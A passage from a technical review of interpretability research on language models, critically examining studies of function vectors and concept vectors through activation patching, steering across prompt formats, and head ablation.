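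- There may be little to restore. Because the wrong options are random, the model may choose "hour" for "minute" even when the solved examples make no sense. If it still gave the right letter a probability of 80%, no patch could gain more than 20 points.
- The patch may come too late. Wong and colleagues found that a model can pick out the right option at the end of that option's line, well before the last token, where the patch goes in.
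- The heads may be the wrong ones. Six of the ten most important heads for multiple choice are not among the top ten for either open-ended format, so their outputs on open-ended prompts may contain little about the concept.

Knowing the effect of patching within multiple choice would help explain the small gain. If it were also about 0.02, the gain would reflect the multiple-choice prompts themselves rather than a mismatch between formats.

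In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) tried a larger intervention. They replaced the residual stream with averages from another task at many positions at once, covering the solved examples in the prompt. In 96% of 50 cases, this made Llama 3.2 3B write a word in capitals when the task in the prompt was to repeat it. The reverse, making the model repeat a word when the task was to write it in capitals, failed in all ten cases. The average success rate over all 56 pairs of tasks was only 16.7%.

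Cheng and Zhang then used pairs of prompts that required the same operation but different output formats. Activations from prompts that turn "cat" into "CAT" never changed the output when the target prompt required "CAT." with a full stop. Activations for counting letters also did not transfer between "5" and "five". But activations from prompts with the answer "word word" transferred to prompts that required "word, word" in 90% of cases. They infer that the model encodes output templates rather than abstract tasks.

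This is weak evidence, partly because each condition has only ten cases, and zero successes out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%. The scoring is a bigger problem. A case counts as transfer only if the output is correct for the source prompt. If the activations represented only "use capital letters", the model would still add the full stop that the target prompt requires. It would write "CAT.", which would count as no transfer. A purely abstract representation would therefore also produce the 0% that Cheng and Zhang take as evidence against one.

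Their results also need not contradict the work on function vectors, which act at a single position, though their title may seem to. They tested the last token of the solved examples, a separator and the first token of the query, whereas researchers add function vectors at the last token of the whole prompt.

### Steering between two competing tasks

For their steering tests, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts that mix two tasks. This example is from their 2025 preprint:

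indoor → outdoor, noise → bruit, western → eastern, add → ajouter, abstract → abstrait, export → ?

Both the antonym "import" and the French "exporter" would be reasonable answers. In the 2026 version, three examples of one concept come first and two English–French translations follow. The model then tends to translate, and the researchers try to push it towards the other concept. They sum the mean outputs of the selected heads into a vector v and add it to the residual stream at the last token:

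h_ℓ ← h_ℓ + αv

The multiplier α sets the strength. They measured the change in the probability of the expected answer over 100 prompts per concept. For the query "salty" in Llama 3.1 70B, these tokens gained the most, in percentage points:

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
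| Multiple choice | "(" +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The concept vector from multiple-choice prompts also raised "fresh" by 12 points and "bland" by 4, so three of the tokens that gained most are plausible opposites of "salty". Across the other concepts and models, function vectors usually had larger effects than concept vectors when the formats matched. When the formats differed, function vectors often lost their positive effect, especially those from multiple-choice prompts, while concept vectors more often kept theirs.

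This seems to conflict with the patching result, where activations from multiple-choice prompts did help open-ended answers. The multiplier, α, may explain the difference. Opiełka and colleagues tried values from 1 to 15 and chose 10 for three models and 15 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Patching inserts one head's output at its normal size, but steering Llama 3.1 70B adds the outputs of five heads at ten times their normal size. This also amplifies any format component, which could be why the opening bracket ranks above "sweet". In the preprint, function vectors worked best at their normal size, though they contained many more heads. Testing the five-head vectors from multiple choice across the full range of α would show whether a smaller value favours "sweet".

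Opiełka and colleagues also measured consistency separately from success. They steered the model with a vector from the matching format and with one from another format, then compared the resulting next-token probabilities by their KL divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_x p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

The divergence measures how much p(x), the probability of token x after steering with the vector from the other format, differs from q(x), its probability after steering with the matching vector. It was averaged over the five layers where the matching vector worked best. The divergence was lower for concept vectors in all four models, and the gap was larger for multiple choice than for French.

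However, the measure makes weak vectors look more consistent. Suppose the right answer starts at 2%. A strong vector raises it to 58% when the formats match and 30% when they don't, while a weak vector raises it to 6% and 4%. Both vectors lose half their effect when the formats differ. But if all the other answers are grouped together, the divergence is 0.16 for the strong vector and 0.004 for the weak one. Concept vectors generally have smaller effects, which accounts for part of their measured consistency. The "salty" example is more convincing because the concept vectors there are almost as strong as the best function vector.

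In another variant, the prompts gave Spanish antonyms followed by Spanish–English translations and ended on "vivo" (alive). Concept vectors from English prompts made the Spanish antonym "muerto" more likely, not the English "dead", although the effects were smaller than in the original test. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the vector strengthens the task "give an antonym", while the prompt determines the language.

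Alternatively, concept vectors may only suppress translation. The prompt contains only two tasks, so anything that weakens one will favour the other, whatever language the examples use. Adding the concept vector for plurals to the same prompts would test this, because that vector should favour antonyms only if suppression is responsible. The paper does not include this test.

### When concept vectors fail to steer

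Concept vectors have little effect when the prompt contains no examples. In the preprint, Opiełka and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector in this setting:

| Model | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 2% |

The 2026 paper also found a minimal effect when the prompt contained no examples. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains. This fits the idea that a concept alone isn't enough to produce an answer. For example, even with the concept "antonym" added, the prompt "fast:" doesn't indicate that the answer should be a single English word.

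Shuffled examples would be a good test of this explanation because they show the model what an answer looks like without systematically showing the relation. Todd and colleagues' function vectors raised accuracy on such prompts to over 90%. If a concept vector also worked there, it probably lacked the answer format in the prompts without examples.

In the preprint, concept vectors from French prompts steered as well as those from English ones, but both function vectors and concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts left performance almost at the baseline. The later paper's positive result for multiple choice therefore depends on changes in the method. It uses five heads instead of three in the 70B model, selected over seven concepts, and different mixed prompts. Opiełka and colleagues also chose the number of heads and the multiplier to maximise the average effect on antonym prompts over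 all three source formats, including multiple choice, so the antonym results, including "salty", are somewhat optimistic. The other six concepts are a fairer test because they weren't used to choose these settings.

### Steering open-ended text with vectors from lettered choices

Researchers were applying vectors built from multiple-choice prompts to open-ended text before anyone compared function vectors across the two formats. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built vectors from pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differ in a single token, then added them at every position after the user's prompt. Raj later used this method.

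Contrastive vectors have an advantage over function vectors when the question format changes. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and options, so subtracting their activations removes most of the format component. If each answer letter stands for the behaviour equally often, the letter's effect should also average out. A function vector is a sum of head outputs with nothing subtracted, so it keeps everything the format contributes. Contrastive vectors could therefore work across formats even if the function vectors from those formats are nearly orthogonal.

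How well they transfer depends on the behaviour. Raj used two-option questions to choose the layer and strength for each behaviour, then kept those settings fixed while four models wrote free text. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated each response from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
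| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering worked in both directions for sycophancy but only in the negative direction for refusal. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score slightly. Raj used 24 prompts per behaviour and did not check the ratings against human ones. It is also unclear whether the change of format caused the failures, because Raj did not build vectors from open-ended responses for comparison. Hallucination in free text may simply be hard to steer. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) did build vectors from open-ended pairs, and the averaged difference was the best method on most datasets there as well. But the paper did not apply vectors from multiple choice to open-ended text.

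A steering vector's effect can change with the writing task. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested style vectors on summaries and emails. The vectors for second-person narration and the use of headers transferred poorly from the setting where the researchers had extracted them, while the effect of the vector for a tweet-like style became much stronger. Some failures to transfer between multiple choice and free text may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to context.

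However, some vectors still work after a much larger change, from text to images. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) studied three models that produce both. For every concept except spatial ones, text-derived vectors had more than 80% of the effect that image-derived vectors had on images, in at least some layers. In two of the models, the text-derived vectors often worked better, probably because the image-derived ones were weak. The same direction can evidently affect both text and images in these models, though steering again doesn't show whether the models use that direction on their own.

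### Removing heads in 17 models

Ablation tests whether a head is necessary for the model's normal operation. Pinier and colleagues ablated heads in 17 models, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used the sequence puzzles, where the correct continuation of "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" is "risk". For each model, they ranked all heads by concept score and, separately, by estimated causal effect. Starting from the top of each ranking, they set the outputs of more and more heads to zero at every token position. They then compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads.

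| Heads removed | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by causal effect (function vector heads) | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Ranked by concept score (concept heads) | 20.7 points | 19.5% |

In every model, removing heads in either ranking's order lowered accuracy more than removing them at random, averaged over the first 30% of heads removed. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the top 125 function vector heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

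The function vector ranking came from open-ended prompts, but Pinier and colleagues measured the damage on multiple-choice prompts answered with a word. Heads that matter in one format therefore matter in the other, at least for these puzzles and when the answers are of the same kind. This result agrees with the cross-format patching, where some of the same heads kept appearing, but it doesn't show that the heads' outputs are similar in the two formats.

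The 20.7-point loss qualifies the claim that concept heads do not drive answers. That claim is based on patching one head at a time, which can miss a contribution spread over many heads. Removing the heads together can reveal such a contribution.

However, 19.5% of heads is far more than the steering tests used. In a model with 5,120 heads, it is about 1,000, while the concept vector that raised "sweet" uses five. Most of those 1,000 heads are far down the ranking, and many may have little to do with the concept. Some must also be function vector heads. Even if the two rankings were unrelated, 19.5% of the function vector heads would be among the 1,000 by chance, and in the study of verbal concepts, the top 100 heads of the two rankings overlapped at least about three times as much as chance predicts. Part of the 20.7 points could come from these shared heads.

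Another problem is that the random sets matched the concept heads in number but not in distribution over layers. The top 150 concept heads in Llama 3.1 70B are all in layers 22 to 39 of 80, and other results from the same study suggest that a head's layer matters a great deal. Pinier and colleagues describe "novelty heads", which attend mainly to a symbol that occurs only once in the sequence. Removing 800 of them in order of their fit to this profile lowered accuracy by 8 points, but removing only 130, chosen to come mostly from around layers 16 to 35, lowered it by 15. Removing random heads from the same layers as the concept heads might therefore lower accuracy much more than removing the random sets they used, which would reduce the 20.7 points.

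The accuracy measure is also strict, since the right word must be the most likely of all possible tokens. A model that still recognises the pattern but no longer answers in the expected form counts as wrong. This applies to both rankings, so the larger loss of accuracy for function vector heads is still informative. The ranking by causal effect was estimated using gradients, but in Llama 3.1 70B its top 150 heads overlapped by 91% with those from full patching.

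### Detection and execution, or a backup circuit

Opiełka and colleagues offer two hypotheses about how concept heads and function vector heads are related. The first is that concept heads detect the task and function vector heads carry it out. They cite Lindsey and colleagues, who found some features in a model that are active whenever a text mentions capital cities and others that are active just before the model names one. They also cite Han and colleagues, who describe in-context learning as encoding a task and then decoding it into an answer.

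Under the backup hypothesis, the two sets of heads work independently, and the concept heads don't normally affect the answer. Researchers have found backup circuits in other models, where some components compensate when others fail. Opiełka and colleagues point out that both sets are in similar layers, so they may run in parallel. They also note that patching did not identify any concept heads as causal. Being in similar layers is weak evidence, though, because both sets are spread over many layers, and a concept head in layer 25 could feed a function vector head in layer 31.

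Adding a concept vector fails to start the task when the prompt has no examples, which counts against the simplest version of the detection-and-execution hypothesis. If the function vector heads needed only the signal "antonym", adding it should be enough. The hypothesis could still hold if execution also needs the answer format, which the examples normally supply.

The patching results are a problem for both hypotheses. A backup should help when the function vector heads lack information about the task, as they do in a corrupted prompt. Yet restoring a concept head did not restore the answer well enough for it to reach the top five. A single head may be too small a part of the backup to do so, but the detection hypothesis could be defended in the same way.

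The ablation results favour detection over a pure backup role for the concept heads. Removing a backup should do little harm while the main circuit is intact, but removing concept heads hurt all 17 models more than removing random heads did. This evidence is not conclusive, because layers and shared heads may also have affected the results. The sequence puzzles also require the model to copy a word from the prompt, whereas the antonym tasks require it to recall one.

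Another experiment by Pinier and colleagues shows that a model can detect a pattern correctly and still give the wrong answer. They removed 130 heads that attend mainly to repeated symbols, which lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 70.5% to 65.0%. A classifier could still identify the pattern from the outputs of later concept heads in every trial, including those the model got wrong. Either hypothesis allows for this, because removing the heads could affect later steps that the concept heads don't control.

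P4 is doubtful but not refuted, because it could still be true for ordinary prompts if the concept heads are only a backup.

Removing both sets of heads together would help show how concept heads affect the answer. If they work only by passing information to function vector heads, removing them should reduce accuracy little further once the function vector heads are gone. If they are a backup, removing them alone should barely reduce accuracy, but removing them after the function vector heads should reduce it a lot. The sets would have to be small, because accuracy that is already near chance can't fall much further. Researchers could also remove only the top concept heads and check whether the outputs of function vector heads in later layers still group by concept within each format. If they no longer did, this would be fairly direct evidence that concept heads supply the function vector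 heads with information about the task.
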